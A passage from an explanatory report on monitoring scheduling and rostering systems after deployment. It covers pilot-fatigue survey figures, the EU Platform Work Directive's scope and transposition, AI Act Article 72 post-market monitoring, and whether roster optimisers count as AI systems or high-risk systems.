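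In the four weeks before the survey, 38.3% of respondents had used captain's discretion at least once and 15.2% at least twice, although official guidance describes it as exceptional. Moneycab's *Sekundenschlaf* gave a higher share for two or more uses in 2023, nearly one in five. The lower figure may be an improvement, but the two surveys covered different pilots and different weeks of the summer. An airline can find its own figure without a survey, because the times in its duty records show every overrun, whether or not anybody filed a report.

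### What EU law requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through apps. Its closest provision to monitoring after release is Article 10, which requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years. Platforms must also tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Workers can ask a person to review significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. Companies must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such a system, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

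Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026).

The EU Platform Work Directive probably doesn't cover most employers that roster their own staff. Its definition, as quoted in Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, requires, among other things, that a service be provided at least partly at a distance by electronic means and at a customer's request, and that organising paid work be an essential part of it. An app that sends temporary nurses to hospitals seems to fit, but a hospital that schedules its own nurses seems not to, even if it uses the same software.

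Article 72 of the EU's AI Act goes further on monitoring. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the developer, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, preamble). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Because the monitoring requirement covers only high-risk systems, in practice it starts on the same dates.

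It is unclear whether a conventional roster optimiser is an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a program an AI system, but later exclude systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate established optimisation methods. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* notes a further tension, because the guidelines elsewhere give optimising a cost function as an example of an AI system's objective.

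The Act's preamble also excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. A planner like Suita's, which uses hand-written constraints and a standard solver, is therefore probably outside the definition. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Read literally, the exclusion for approximating established methods might even cover a neural network that imitates a conventional optimiser, which would be odd because such networks can break rules that the optimiser enforces.

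Even a planner that counts as AI would not automatically be high-risk. The employment category includes systems that allocate tasks according to a worker's behaviour or personal traits. A planner that picks whoever has been off longest doesn't obviously do that, but one that gave the best shifts to the most punctual drivers would. For power dispatch, the classification depends on whether the planner is a safety component. Under the amended Act, as published in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems used only for performance optimisation are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An operator would have to know its planner's worst-case behaviour to decide whether it is one.
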